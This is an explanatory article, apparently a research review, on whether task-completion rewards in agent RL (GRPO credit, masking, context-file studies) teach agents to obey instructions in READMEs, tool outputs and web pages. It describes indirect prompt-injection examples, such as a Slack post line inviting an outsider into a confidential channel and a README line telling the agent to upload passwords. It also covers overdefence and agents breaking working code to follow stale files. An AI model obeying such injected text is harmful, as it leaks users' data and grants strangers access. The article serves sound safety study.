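# Task-completion rewards and whether they teach AI agents to obey instructions found in files, tool outputs and web pages

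## Training agents with task-completion rewards, and the text agents read

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to work on a task. It can run commands, edit files or click through a website, and it continues until it declares the task finished. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, defines an agent as a model plus a harness. The harness is the software that executes the model's commands, returns the results and controls what text the model sees.

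Developers improve agents with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a score, and the training algorithm makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. Earlier reinforcement learning for language models mostly scored one answer to one prompt. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* that agent training differs because the model acts over many steps and sees only part of its surroundings at any time. What it reads at each step depends on its earlier actions. A training run therefore contains a lot of text that nobody placed in the prompt, such as project documentation, error messages and web pages.

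Some of the text agents read contains instructions, and following them often helps complete the task. Attackers can write such instructions too. This raises the question of whether rewarding agents for completing tasks teaches them to obey any instruction they come across, whoever wrote it.

### One run of a coding agent

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a failing test in a Python project. The harness assembles the model's input from a system prompt (standing instructions from the agent's developer), a list of tools and the user's request. The model first outputs a command to run the test. The harness runs the command and adds the result to the input. The test stopped because it could not find a database.

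The model then prints the project's README, where its developers explain how to use it. One line reads "Run ./setup.sh before running the tests." The model runs the script, which creates a small test database. Now the test fails for the reason the user cares about, a rounding error. The model edits a function, runs the test again, sees it pass and declares the task finished. In training, a grading program then checks the result.

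Gandhi, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Endless Terminals*, used a training loop nearly this simple on 3,255 automatically generated command-line tasks. The model writes one command per turn, and the harness replies with a note on whether the command succeeded, followed by its output. The run ends when the model writes "done" or reaches the limit of 16 turns or 16,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The shell output enters the conversation as the next user message, so a README printed to the screen reaches the model the same way a user's request does.

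*RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's run formally. The agent receives a request *u* and starts in an environment state *s*₀. At turn *j* it sees a context *c*ⱼ, which contains the system prompt, the tool list, the request and all earlier actions and results. It then either calls a tool, which changes the state and returns an observation *o*ⱼ, or writes a final answer. The run ends in a state *s*_J and succeeds if a check *G*ᵤ(*s*_J) holds. In the example, the README is one of the observations, and the final state is the repaired project. The check depends only on the final state, not on how the agent reached it.

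A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, including every action the agent took and everything it read. Training normally collects several rollouts of the same task and compares them. Gandhi and colleagues sampled 16 per task. In the example, the agent would run the setup script in some rollouts and might never open the README in others.

### How training grades the finished task

An outcome reward is a single reward at the end of a rollout that depends on whether the agent completed the task. For coding, the grader is usually a set of tests. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic-SWE*, trained models of 4 and 9 billion parameters to resolve issues in software projects. A rollout earns 1 if the task's tests reproduce their recorded pass and fail outcomes exactly, and 0 otherwise. The program that runs the tests is available only during grading. The setup also removes the correct fix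 from the project's version history so that the agent cannot look it up. The other conditions concern form and budget. For example, a malformed tool call ends the rollout with a reward of zero or, in the later runs, minus one.

Gandhi and colleagues grade command-line tasks in much the same way. At the end, hidden tests check the machine for, say, a file with the right contents or a changed configuration. The tests must fail on the untouched machine, which rules out tasks that an agent could pass without doing any work. The reward is either 1 or 0.

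Software setup is also a training task, and the one closest to the README example. *EvoConfig* (2026) defines the task as starting with a clean machine and a code repository (a project's folder of files and their history) and reaching an environment in which the project's unit tests can run. The natural reward is whether the setup works. Checking that for thousands of attempts takes many isolated containers, so *PIPer* (2025) replaces execution during training with a language model that reads the setup script and imitates the rule-based check.

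Web tasks are harder to grade because an outsider cannot inspect a live site's database. Chae, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, had a coding agent build working copies of 149 websites, whose databases a grading program can query. One task is to find the cheapest apartment listing in Columbus, Ohio; the program looks up the answer and compares it with the agent's. They then fine-tuned the model on the rollouts that passed, which is a simpler method than most reinforcement learning. For open-ended tasks, a second model often judges whether the agent succeeded. In *Weblica* (2026), GPT-4o does this using the task, the agent's actions and the screenshots; it agreed with human evaluators 88% of the time. The reward in *OpenWebRL* (2026) combines a judge of this kind with fixed rules, such as requiring the agent to submit a final answer.

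Outcome rewards are common but not universal. The web training in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) adds rewards for verified progress, such as reaching a required page or creating the right record, and subtracts reward when the site rejects an action. The final checks are also imperfect. Liu and colleagues audited 17,861 coding tasks and found 5,351 on which a plausible but wrong repair still earned full reward. On the recreated websites, human raters judged the automatic grader correct on 76% of the tasks they examined.

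In the README example, a check of the final state can't detect why the agent ran the setup script. One agent runs it because the README told it to. Another reads the script first, sees that it creates the missing database and runs it for that reason. Both leave the project in the same state, so both earn a reward of 1. A judge given the whole action sequence has more evidence, but developers ask it whether the agent completed the task, not why the agent ran a command.

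### Instructions, information and context files

Environment text is anything the agent reads while working that neither the user nor the system prompt wrote: a README, a tool output, an error message, a web page. It can carry instructions or information, and the two need separating. "Run ./setup.sh before running the tests" is an instruction, since it names an action and directs the reader to take it. "The tests need Python 3.12" is information. It leaves the agent to decide whether to install that version, switch to a copy already on the machine or report the problem. An agent that gets better at using version requirements has learned something about software. An agent that gets better at doing what a file directs has learned something an attacker can use. (False information can also mislead an agent, but that is a different failure from obedience.)

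Instructions and information are hard to separate in practice, because an agent can treat an instruction as information. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, gives tool outputs no authority by default. The model should treat any instructions in them as facts about what the text contains. Under this rule, "Run ./setup.sh" is evidence of how the project's authors prepare their tests, and the agent may well run the script because of it.

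How a text reaches the agent also matters. A context file is a repository file written for coding agents, usually AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. According to *Agent READMEs* (2025), these files record information such as a project's architecture, test commands and coding conventions, so developers don't have to repeat it in every session. Some are short, such as one bioinformatics library's 21-line AGENTS.md. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) explains that the agent detects the file at the start of a session and adds its content to the prompt, where it stays for the whole run.

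If the line about setup.sh were in AGENTS.md, the model would receive it before its first action, as part of its instructions. In the example, the line is in the README, so the model receives it only when it prints the file, along with the rest of the contents. The same person may have written both files. The instructions in AGENTS.md are the user's if the user wrote them, but if the user downloaded the project from the internet, the harness may still load a stranger's text as instructions.

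### Authorised instructions and injected ones

An agent should follow authorised instructions in environment text, meaning those that the user's request asks it to carry out, explicitly or by clear implication. Someone who asks an agent to fix a failing test, for example, would expect it to follow the project's own instructions for preparing the tests. OpenAI likewise holds that a user who asks for a coding task implicitly delegates some authority to AGENTS and README files and to relevant code comments.

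OpenAI ranks an AGENTS.md file in the working directory above a stray text file in a downloads folder, and gives a random web page no trust. The model should follow an instruction that is clearly intended and low in risk, ignore one that is unrelated to the task, and ask when an instruction might be intended but could have serious side effects. Explicit permission to follow a source does not cover every instruction in it. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user tells the assistant to follow the security procedures on a company wiki, but someone has tampered with the page to add an instruction to switch off two-factor authentication. The assistant should stop and check with the user.

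*Appreciation Teaches Unauthorized Execution* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) isolates authorisation more cleanly than the README example can. It pairs a file containing an instruction with two different requests. The first asks the agent to read the file, report its contents "and complete the task described in it", and the second omits that last clause. The agent should carry out the instruction under the first request but only report it under the second. Because the file is identical in both cases, the agent can tell them apart only by the request.

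In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in something the agent will read, such as an e-mail, a shared document or a web page, so that the agent serves the attacker. The attacker has no access to the user's request or to the model. In one of Wang and colleagues' test cases, the user asks for a summary of a Slack post, to which the attacker has added a line asking the agent to invite an outside account into the company's confidential leadership channel. In the README example, the attacker might follow the setup instructions with a line telling the agent to upload the user's passwords.

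The attack success rate is the share of attacked runs in which the agent carries out the injected instruction. Wang and colleagues measure it from the state of the system afterwards, by checking whether the outside account has joined the channel, and not from the agent's own report. It should be read alongside benign utility, the share of tasks the agent completes when nobody is attacking it. As Dhouib and colleagues point out, a model that stops calling tools or gives up early will have a low attack success rate while failing at its job. Observations can legitimately contain instructions (their example is a message telling the reader to enter a code sent to an inbox), so an agent that ignores them all leaves authorised tasks unfinished, a failure called overdefence.

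### The argument in four premises

The case for thinking that task rewards teach indiscriminate obedience runs as follows.

1. Reward training strengthens every action in a successful rollout, including the action of obeying a line in a file.
2. Obeying environment text raises the chance that a rollout succeeds.
3. The rule that the agent learns as a result ignores who wrote the instruction and whether the user authorised it.
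4. The agent applies that rule to instructions that attackers plant.

The conclusion depends on all four. If one of them fails, agents may still follow injected instructions, but the task rewards would not be the cause. Earlier training can make a language model ready to follow instructions before agent training begins.

Premise 1 concerns the training algorithm. The system of Liu and colleagues compares each rollout's reward with the average for its task and applies the difference equally to every token the model wrote. It does not train on tool outputs, so the model is trained on what it writes after reading a README, not on the README itself. In a successful rollout of the example, training reinforces each token of the command that runs the setup script as strongly as each token of the edit that fixes the rounding error. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes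 this property as a shortcoming, because a reward for final success gives coding agents little direct guidance about intermediate decisions.

Whether obedience helps depends on the task. In the example it does, because an agent without the database cannot run the test and has to guess at the repair. Other projects have setup instructions that are out of date, or that a capable agent could work out from the error message alone. Premise 2 holds only if the helpful cases are common enough, among the tasks developers train on, for obedient rollouts to earn more reward on average than other rollouts.

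The third premise concerns what the model generalises from its successes. A source-blind rule is a learned habit of following instructions regardless of who wrote them or whether the user authorised them. An agent could instead learn to follow a file's instructions only when they serve the user's request. If every README in training is honest and relevant, both rules produce the same actions and earn the same reward, so the reward does not determine which one the agent learns. Wang and colleagues make this point about agents that learn from their users' approval after release. In their setup, every request during learning authorises the task in the file, so the agent never sees how to behave when the user has not asked for it. They call the resulting mistake authorisation conflation. The agent learns to carry out whatever a text says from examples that were legitimate only because the user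 had asked. Ordinary coding tasks differ in a way that could matter, because the user asks for a working test and may never mention the file.

Premise 4 assumes that the rule learned in training also applies during an attack. The attacker's instruction may resemble those that earned reward, for example by posing as another setup step, or it may ask for something no training task involved, such as inviting a stranger into a private channel. A habit of running setup scripts might not extend to the second kind of request. The learned rule must also persist through the developer's other training, including any meant to make the model distrust such text.

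## How a reward for the finished task credits the step of obeying a file

Testing premise 1 requires examining how a training algorithm uses a single score at the end of a rollout to change the probability of everything the model wrote during that rollout.

### The policy gradient

A language model writes one token at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, given all the text in its context, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Training changes the probabilities by adjusting the model's weights.

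A policy-gradient method makes these adjustments from the model's own scored attempts. The simplest version, as Zhang and colleagues explain, is called REINFORCE. To decide whether a reward counts as high or low, it subtracts a baseline, usually an estimate of the reward the model would ordinarily earn on that task. The difference is the advantage, *A*. For each token *z* that the model wrote in context *c*, the weights move in proportion to

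*A* × ∇ log π(*z* | *c*)

Here π(*z* | *c*) is the probability the model gave that token, and ∇ log π(*z* | *c*) is the change in the weights that raises that probability fastest. The update makes the token more likely in that context if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

This expression has no term for the token's purpose. When the agent in the README example writes "./setup.sh", training changes the probability of those characters in a context that happens to contain the README's instruction.

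### Comparing rollouts of the same task

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) takes its baseline from other attempts at the same task. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it for mathematics problems. The model answers each problem 64 times, and an answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. GRPO doesn't need the second network that the older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains to predict the reward. In its basic form, GRPO gives every token of an answer the same advantage.

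Agent developers kept this rule when they adopted the algorithm, although an agent's rollout is much longer than an answer to a mathematics problem. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers on credit assignment, the problem of deciding which actions in a rollout the reward should strengthen or weaken. In one software-repair setup in the survey, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per attempt. GRPO applies a single number to the whole attempt. If the agent makes one wrong tool call at turn 3 and fails, dozens of sensible later actions receive the same penalty as the mistake.

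The calculations below use a simpler variant of GRPO, in which the advantage is the reward minus the group mean. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposed it after finding that standard GRPO biases the updates by dividing by the standard deviation and by the length of each answer. Dividing by the standard deviation rescales the advantages in a group without changing their signs, but gives extra weight to tasks that the model almost always or almost never solves. Standard GRPO also caps how far one update can move a token's probability and penalises the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself. The calculations leave out both of these, although they restrain the effect described here.

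### Why training skips the text that tools return

A rollout mixes tokens the model wrote with tokens from the environment. If training treated them alike, a successful rollout in which the agent printed the README would make the model more likely to write that README itself. This makes little sense, because the model didn't choose those words, so Liu and colleagues, like most developers, mask environment text. Masking leaves its tokens out of the loss, the quantity that training minimises.

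*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) documents the practice for models that answer questions with a search engine. It marks each token 1 if the model wrote it and 0 if it came from a retrieved passage, and only tokens marked 1 count in training. The same 7-billion-parameter model averaged 0.431 on seven question-answering benchmarks when trained with this mask and 0.343 when trained without it. *PiCA* (2026) uses the same kind of mask for a search agent. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) mentions work that departs from the practice by deliberately training agents to predict the next observation.

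Masking might look like a safeguard. If the README never enters the loss, it is not obvious how training could teach the model to obey it. The answer is that the loss contains the probability of the agent's command *given* everything that came before, and the README is part of what came before. A successful rollout raises

π("./setup.sh" | request, failed test, README)

and the model computes this probability by processing the README's words. The update therefore also changes how the model processes them. In Search-R1, for example, the model learned to call the search engine more often as training went on, although the mask kept the search results out of the loss.

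### Eight rollouts of the README task

Suppose the agent attempts the failing-test task eight times and opens the README every time. In five rollouts it obeys the README by running the setup script, and four of these end in a correct repair. In the other three it skips the script and works from the source code alone, and one of these succeeds.

Five of the eight rollouts earn a reward of 1, so the group mean is 0.625. Each success has an advantage of 1 − 0.625 = +0.375, and each failure has 0 − 0.625 = −0.625.

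| Rollouts | Number | Advantage of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeyed, succeeded | 4 | +0.375 | +1.500 |
| Obeyed, failed | 1 | −0.625 | −0.625 |
| Did not obey, succeeded | 1 | +0.375 | +0.375 |
| Did not obey, failed | 2 | −0.625 | −1.250 |

The advantages sum to +0.875 for the rollouts that obeyed the file and −0.875 for the others, so the update makes running the script more likely. Dividing by the standard deviation, about 0.48, would change these sums to roughly +1.81 and −1.81 but leave the direction of the update the same.

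The credit can be wrong within a single rollout. In the obeying rollout that failed, the agent might have run the script, seen the rounding error and then edited the wrong function. Training on that rollout still lowers the probability of the setup command. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) derives a general version of this problem, in which tool calls made right after an execution failure receive negative credit if the final answer is wrong, even when they repaired the failure. Likewise, the rollout that succeeded without the script strengthens whatever the agent did instead, even if that was a lucky guess. The overall update favours obedience only because the obeying rollouts did better as a group.

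### The average push on one yes-or-no choice

Another set of eight rollouts would give different totals. To find the average, treat obedience as a single choice made after reading the README. Let *p* be the probability that the agent obeys, *s*₁ the success rate when it obeys, and *s*₀ the success rate when it does not. The expected reward is

*J* = *p* *s*₁ + (1 − *p*) *s*₀

It is easiest to describe the agent's inclination by its log-odds, θ = log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which can take any value while *p* stays between 0 and 1. When θ rises slightly, *p* rises at the rate *p*(1 − *p*). The expected reward therefore changes at the rate

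d*J*/dθ = *p*(1 − *p*)(*s*₁ − *s*₀)

This is the average push on the log-odds of obeying. The training program does not know *s*₁ or *s*₀, but it gets the same result from samples. *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* (2021) gives the usual estimator for choices of this kind. With reward *R* and baseline *b*, a rollout that obeys contributes (*R* − *b*)(1 − *p*), and one that does not contributes −(*R* − *b*)*p*. Weighting each case by how often it occurs gives

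*p*(1 − *p*)(*s*₁ − *b*) − (1 − *p*)*p*(*s*₀ − *b*) = *p*(1 − *p*)(*s*₁ − *s*₀)

The baseline cancels. It makes the updates less noisy and has no effect on their average.

If an agent obeys 60% of the time, and succeeds in 80% of the attempts in which it obeys and 30% of the others, the push is 0.6 × 0.4 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.12. The frequencies in the eight rollouts above (5/8, 4/5 and 1/3) give nearly the same value, 0.109, which is the +0.875 from the table divided by eight. In GRPO, each rollout's reward is also part of the mean that the algorithm subtracts from it, which shrinks the average push by a factor of (*N* − 1)/*N* for a group of *N* rollouts, or 7/8 here. An appendix to *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) shows that such a constant factor doesn't change the training dynamics, because the learning rate can absorb it.

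The figure of 0.12 gives the direction and relative strength of the push towards obeying. It doesn't predict how much more often the agent will obey after an update, because a real model has billions of weights and uses the same ones for every other decision. The success rates also shift as the agent improves. An agent that learns to create a missing database from the error message alone will succeed more often without the README, which raises *s*₀ and weakens the push towards obeying.

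### Instructions that make no difference to success

If obeying has no effect on success, *s*₁ equals *s*₀ and the average push is zero. For example, if the database is already on the machine and the script does nothing, rollouts that run the script succeed as often as rollouts that don't, so the positive and negative credit cancel on average.

A step that has no effect on the outcome occurs at the same rate in successful and failed rollouts, so its positive and negative updates under GRPO should cancel on average. This seems to contradict the common claim that GRPO wrongly makes useless steps more likely. *Every Step Counts* (2026), which draws that conclusion, calls a step useless if removing it would not change the outcome. It proves that such a step receives a positive update whenever it occurs in a successful rollout with above-average reward. The proof is correct for a single rollout,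 but the agent also takes useless steps in rollouts that fail, where they receive negative updates.

Premise 1 therefore needs amending. Each successful rollout does strengthen obeying, but the average effect over many rollouts is positive only if obeying raises the success rate. That is premise 2, so premise 1 adds no independent support to the argument. Training can even discourage obeying a needless instruction. In the training loop of Gandhi and colleagues, a run ends after 16 turns, so an agent that spends turns on pointless setup has fewer left for the task.

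But the cancellation holds only on average, and a training group is small. Suppose four of eight rollouts obey a useless instruction, four ignore it, and every rollout has a 50% chance of success. Obedient and disobedient rollouts will succeed equally often in only 27% of such groups. In 36%, the obedient rollouts happen to succeed more often, so training strengthens obedience even though the instruction didn't help. In the remaining 36%, training weakens obedience.

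Successful runs can contain many useless steps. *TRIAGE* (2026) describes an agent in a simulated household whose task was to put a cool apple in a bin. The agent examined the fridge 15 times in a row without changing anything, wandered among other containers, found an apple at step 29 and finished at step 33. If every token gets the same advantage, all 15 inspections receive credit for the success.

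Chance credit of this kind is a weak explanation for a general habit of obedience, because it pushes the agent towards ignoring files as often as towards obeying them, and most of it averages out over thousands of tasks. It matters more for a narrow habit, such as a response to one unusual kind of instruction that appears in only a handful of training tasks. If the agent happens to succeed several times when it responds that way, there are few later examples to offset the credit, and the reward does not correct the habit when success does not depend on it.

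### Agents that already obey

The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is largest when the agent obeys half the time and approaches zero at both extremes. With the same success rates of 80% and 30%, the push is about 0.005 for an agent that obeys 99% of the time, compared with 0.12 for one that obeys 60% of the time. The push is so small at 99% because about 92% of groups of eight will contain only rollouts that obeyed, so the algorithm can't compare obeying with disobeying in those groups.

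A model that already follows nearly every setup instruction when agent training begins therefore has little more to learn about obeying them from task rewards. If it later follows an attacker's instructions too, most of that tendency probably came from earlier training. Obedience is also harder to unlearn for the same reason. If obeying started to lose the agent its reward, an agent that almost always obeyed would rarely produce the disobedient rollouts that would earn it.

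However, the probability *p* can vary between instructions. An agent might run setup scripts 99% of the time but act on a request buried in an error message only 40% of the time. If obeying helped equally in both cases, training would strengthen the second habit much more, because the agent's behavior there is less settled. Training can therefore cause large changes in particular situations even if the agent follows most instructions at the start.

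Training also stalls when all the rollouts of a task earn nearly the same reward. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) proves that the expected update for an input is close to zero when its rewards barely vary, whether the model is doing well or badly. If all eight rollouts repair the test, every advantage is zero, even if only half of them obeyed the README. Most of the training signal comes from tasks the agent sometimes fails, and these are also the tasks where a file's instructions can affect whether it succeeds.

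### Whether finer credit would remove the push

GRPO gives one score to all 64 turns, so an algorithm that scored each step separately might stop rewarding the agent for obeying files. Researchers have developed many such methods, and most of them try to estimate how much a step changed the chance of success.

PPO's second network predicts the final reward from each point in the rollout, while a process reward model scores intermediate steps directly. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) interprets that score as the probability that the final answer will be correct, given the steps so far. *Rewarding Progress* (2024) instead rewards each step by how much it changes the likelihood of success, so a step isn't credited for starting from a good position.

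Apply a perfect version of this to the agent that obeys 60% of the time. Before it chooses, its chance of success is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60. If it runs the script, the chance rises to 0.80, so the step earns +0.20. If it declines, the chance falls to 0.30 and the step earns −0.30. Putting these numbers into the estimator gives

0.6 × 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.12

This update is the same as before, which follows from a general result. *Extra Material*, part of OpenAI's teaching notes on reinforcement learning, proves that replacing the reward a rollout received with the expected reward after each action leaves the average policy gradient unchanged.

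Finer credit reduces the noise. Measured against the expected reward of 0.60, whole-rollout scoring gives an obeying rollout +0.40 when it succeeds and −0.60 when it fails, whereas perfect step scoring gives the setup command +0.20 every time. Perfect step scoring also gives a useless step zero, which removes the chance credit described above. But a step that helped still gets credit, and more reliably, so where a file's instructions are useful, finer credit could teach the agent to follow them from fewer rollouts.

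Search agents show the same pattern. *TRACE* (2026) estimates credit for each turn, and in its successful examples nearly all the credit goes to the search or page visit that first supplies the missing fact. Redundant searches receive almost none. In a coding task, a README with instructions for creating a missing database has much the same role, so the turn in which the agent follows those instructions would plausibly receive the credit.

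Step scores are also imperfect in practice. *C3* (Jian, Pan and colleagues, 2026) examined a PPO run for a search agent and flagged malformed tool calls and repeated searches. PPO's learned predictions are supposed to separate good steps from bad ones, but 29% of the 63,511 tokens in the flagged passages received a positive advantage. The flagged behaviour nevertheless became rarer during training, as one would expect if its average credit was negative.

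Another method removes a step and replays the rest of the rollout to see whether the task still succeeds. *TrajEvolve* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this to label steps as necessary or redundant. Necessary steps get a bonus, and redundant ones lower the reward of the whole rollout. In the README example, the label would depend on the task and the grader. If the user had asked for a working test environment, removing the setup script would make the task fail, so obeying the README would earn the bonus. If the user had asked for the function to be repaired and the grader supplied its own database, the agent's edit would still pass when replayed without the script. The script would then be labelled redundant, even though the agent found the rounding error only because the script let the test run. *TrajEvolve* recognises a related limit and exempts actions that only gather information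 from the replay test, counting them all as necessary. Running a setup script both changes the machine and makes information available, so it falls between the exempt actions and the tested ones.

Experiments on safety fit the view that finer credit helps somewhat without solving the problem. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) trained search agents on ordinary questions, then gave them harmful requests with a short prompt that made them search at once. Agents trained with either PPO or GRPO sent more harmful search queries than the original models did, and GRPO caused the larger decline in safety. Yang and colleagues suggest that GRPO's uniform credit is the likely reason, though they did not isolate it from the other differences between the algorithms. The harmful requests came from the user, so the result bears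 only indirectly on instructions in files. In a closer test, Wang and colleagues scored each of the agent's turns separately as +1, 0 or −1, and obedience to injected instructions still rose.

Scoring steps separately could discourage obedience if the scorer used a criterion other than how much each step contributed to success. Jian and colleagues, for example, reverse the positive credit on any passage that a detector flags as undesirable, even when the rollout succeeds. Applying this to instructions in files would require a detector that can tell authorised instructions from unauthorised ones. Even an accurate estimate of a step's contribution to success does not contain that information.

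## Whether following instructions in files and pages helps finish the task

Reinforcement learning agents used manuals long before language models could run commands. In 2011, Branavan, Silver and Barzilay built a program that learned to use the official manual of the strategy game *Civilization II* and won more games than the same program without it. In *RTFM* (2019), Zhong and colleagues trained agents in small invented worlds whose rules changed from game to game, so an agent had to read a document describing the rules to win reliably.

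In both cases, reading the text helped the agent win. Premise 2 similarly assumes that in ordinary training tasks, rollouts that obey environment text succeed more often, so *s*₁ is larger than *s*₀. Most experiments instead compare how often an agent succeeds with and without a text. That difference also includes the value of any information in the text, and agents don't always follow the instructions. If an agent obeys a file's instructions 60% of the time and gets nothing else from the file, a 3-point gain in success rate from having the file means that obeying adds 5 points.

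### Fixing issues with and without a context file

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026), a study from ETH Zurich, tested context files on two sets of coding tasks. The first set has 138 new tasks from 12 lesser-known Python projects whose developers maintain a context file. The second is the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, which come from popular projects without one. Four agent-model combinations attempted each task without a context file and with one generated by a coding agent. They also attempted the new tasks with the developers' own file.

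The developers' files raised the success rate by an average of 2.4 percentage points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.21). Generated files lowered it by 0.5 points on SWE-bench Lite and by 2 points on the new tasks, which could also be chance. The effect on cost was clearer. Generated files raised the cost of a task by 20% on one set and 23% on the other, and developers' files raised it by up to 19%.

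The agents followed the context files. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the context file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. Their use of project-specific tools rose from under 0.05 times per task to 2.5. They also ran more tests and read more files, but following the context files didn't make them noticeably more successful.

One likely reason is that Gloaguen and colleagues install each project's software before the agent starts, so the agent gains nothing by following a line such as "Run ./setup.sh". Pipelines that produce coding tasks in bulk also install software in advance. The *SWE-rebench* (2025) pipeline has a language model find the files most likely to contain installation instructions, such as the README, and turn them into a recipe for installing the project and running its tests. In the failing-test example, this would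 put the database on the machine before the first rollout, so running the setup script would no longer give the agent an advantage.

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) also found no measurable effect on correctness. The study covers 17 tasks from three projects and 288 graded runs. Claude Code passed 53.3% of its runs without a context file and 55.6% with the file in its prompt, while Codex passed 58.8% without it and 56.9% with it. In a third condition, the agents could look things up in a set of wiki pages, and they did no better. The study could have missed even a large effect. In Khatri's simulation, a study of this size would detect a true 30-point effect only 57% of the time.

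Khatri's inspection of the near misses is more informative than the averages. The agents mostly failed because they wrote the wrong code, not because they lacked a fact the file could have supplied. For example, one task required a program to refresh its login token in advance, but the agent wrote code that retried after a failure.

The AGENTS.md file did change Claude Code's behaviour in one project, where it includes a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With the file in its prompt, Claude Code ran the full suite 2.44 times per attempt instead of 3.67, and its average time fell from 2,689 to 2,066 seconds. This result comes from five tasks, and Khatri found it only after the main analysis. Even if the saving is real, it would not increase an outcome reward that has no time limit.

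Khatri looked separately at four tasks that Codex sometimes solved and sometimes failed, the kind that supplies most of the training signal. Codex passed 58% of these runs without the file and 42% with it, a difference of two runs out of twelve. This gives no sign of a benefit and is only weak evidence of harm. Whether a task has mixed results also depends on the agent. Of the 15 tasks that both agents attempted, six had mixed results for one agent but not the other.

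### What context files contain and how often agents comply

Context files contain many instructions, so a shortage of instructions can't explain why the files might have little effect on success. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) examined 22,854 popular and active GitHub repositories and found that 26.3% had an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file. Zarzycki used language models to split the files into statements and classify them. On average, 52.6% of a repository's statements were rules, 29.8% were descriptions and the rest were references such as commands and pointers. Of the repositories with a file, 98.2% had at least one rule. A human reviewer agreed with the models' division between rules and descriptions in a little over 80% of the cases checked.

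Many of these rules concern things a test suite can't detect. Among files with rules on commit messages (the notes that accompany a change), 36.7% require a standard format. An agent that ignores the format still fixes the bug and gets the same reward as one that follows it, so *s*₁ equals *s*₀. Zarzycki also found that 74.0% of directives come without a reason, which makes it harder for an agent to tell which ones matter for the task.

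Agents often follow the instructions in context files, but far from always. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) compared the instructions in 621 versions of context files with the changes that agents later committed to the same projects. They had a language model write a checking script for each instruction whose effects would be visible in a commit, and could evaluate 2,053 instructions this way. The median compliance rate was 100%, because 54.4% of the instructions were followed in every relevant commit. The mean was only 59.8%, largely because another 37.3% were followed in none.

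These figures are rough because the median instruction had three relevant commits, and only 71.3% of the scripts the researchers inspected correctly tested the instruction. The researchers also didn't compare these projects with ones that lack the file, so an agent that follows a naming convention may be copying the surrounding code. The tool counts of Gloaguen and colleagues are better evidence of obedience because they show what agents do when nobody mentions the tool.

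Even among instructions with at least five relevant commits, 86.2% showed the all-or-nothing pattern. If that pattern also holds among rollouts of one task, task rewards will do little to change it, because *p*(1 − *p*) is close to zero at both extremes.

### Outdated instructions

In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) tested what agents do when a context file is wrong. They built 40 small Python projects in which the file prescribes one convention and the existing code uses another, such as printing messages instead of logging them. Claude Code and Codex then added a feature to each project, in 320 runs. In half the runs, the user's own instruction file contained an extra sentence that gave existing code precedence over documentation.

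In the 160 runs without that sentence, 90.1% of the agents' choices followed the outdated file. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. In the runs with the sentence, 91.4% of choices followed the code.

In 140 of the 160 runs without the sentence, the agent left the existing code largely alone and used the outdated convention, or occasionally the current one, in its new code. All 140 passed the tests and so would have earned a reward based on them. In the other 20, Codex rewrote working modules to match the file, and the tests failed in 17. One rewrite replaced a definition that the original tests needed to import.

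If the rewrite is treated as a single choice, training pushes strongly against it. Codex rewrote the code in 25% of its runs and passed 15% of those, compared with 100% of the rest, so the push is 0.25 × 0.75 × (0.15 − 1) = −0.16. In the README example, the push towards obeying was +0.12. The calculation pools all 40 projects, although the rewrites occurred in only 12 of them. Training on such tasks would discourage Codex from breaking working code to comply with a file. It would do little to stop either agent from using outdated conventions in new code, because doing so didn't lower the reward.

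Xu and Wu attribute the obedience to how the harness delivers the two sources. The context file reaches the model as an instruction, while the code arrives as tool output, which developers train models to give lower priority. If they are right, the agents followed the file because they were trained on whose instructions take priority, and task rewards may have played no part. The result may also not extend to a README, which, like the code, normally arrives as tool output.

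### Setting up software

Following instructions seems more likely to help in setup tasks, because a project's documentation often describes the steps that the grader checks. *Automated Benchmark Generation for Repository-Level Coding Tasks* (2025), which introduces a program called SetupAgent, comes closest to testing this with and without a README. SetupAgent set up 44 repositories when it had all its sources, 33 when it had only the configuration files for a project's automated tests, and 15 when it had only text files.

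Using text as well as the configuration files raised the total from 33 to 44, but text was the weaker source on its own. Such configuration files list commands that a server runs regularly, so someone is likely to notice when the commands stop working. An agent can learn the right commands from the files without obeying any sentence addressed to a reader.

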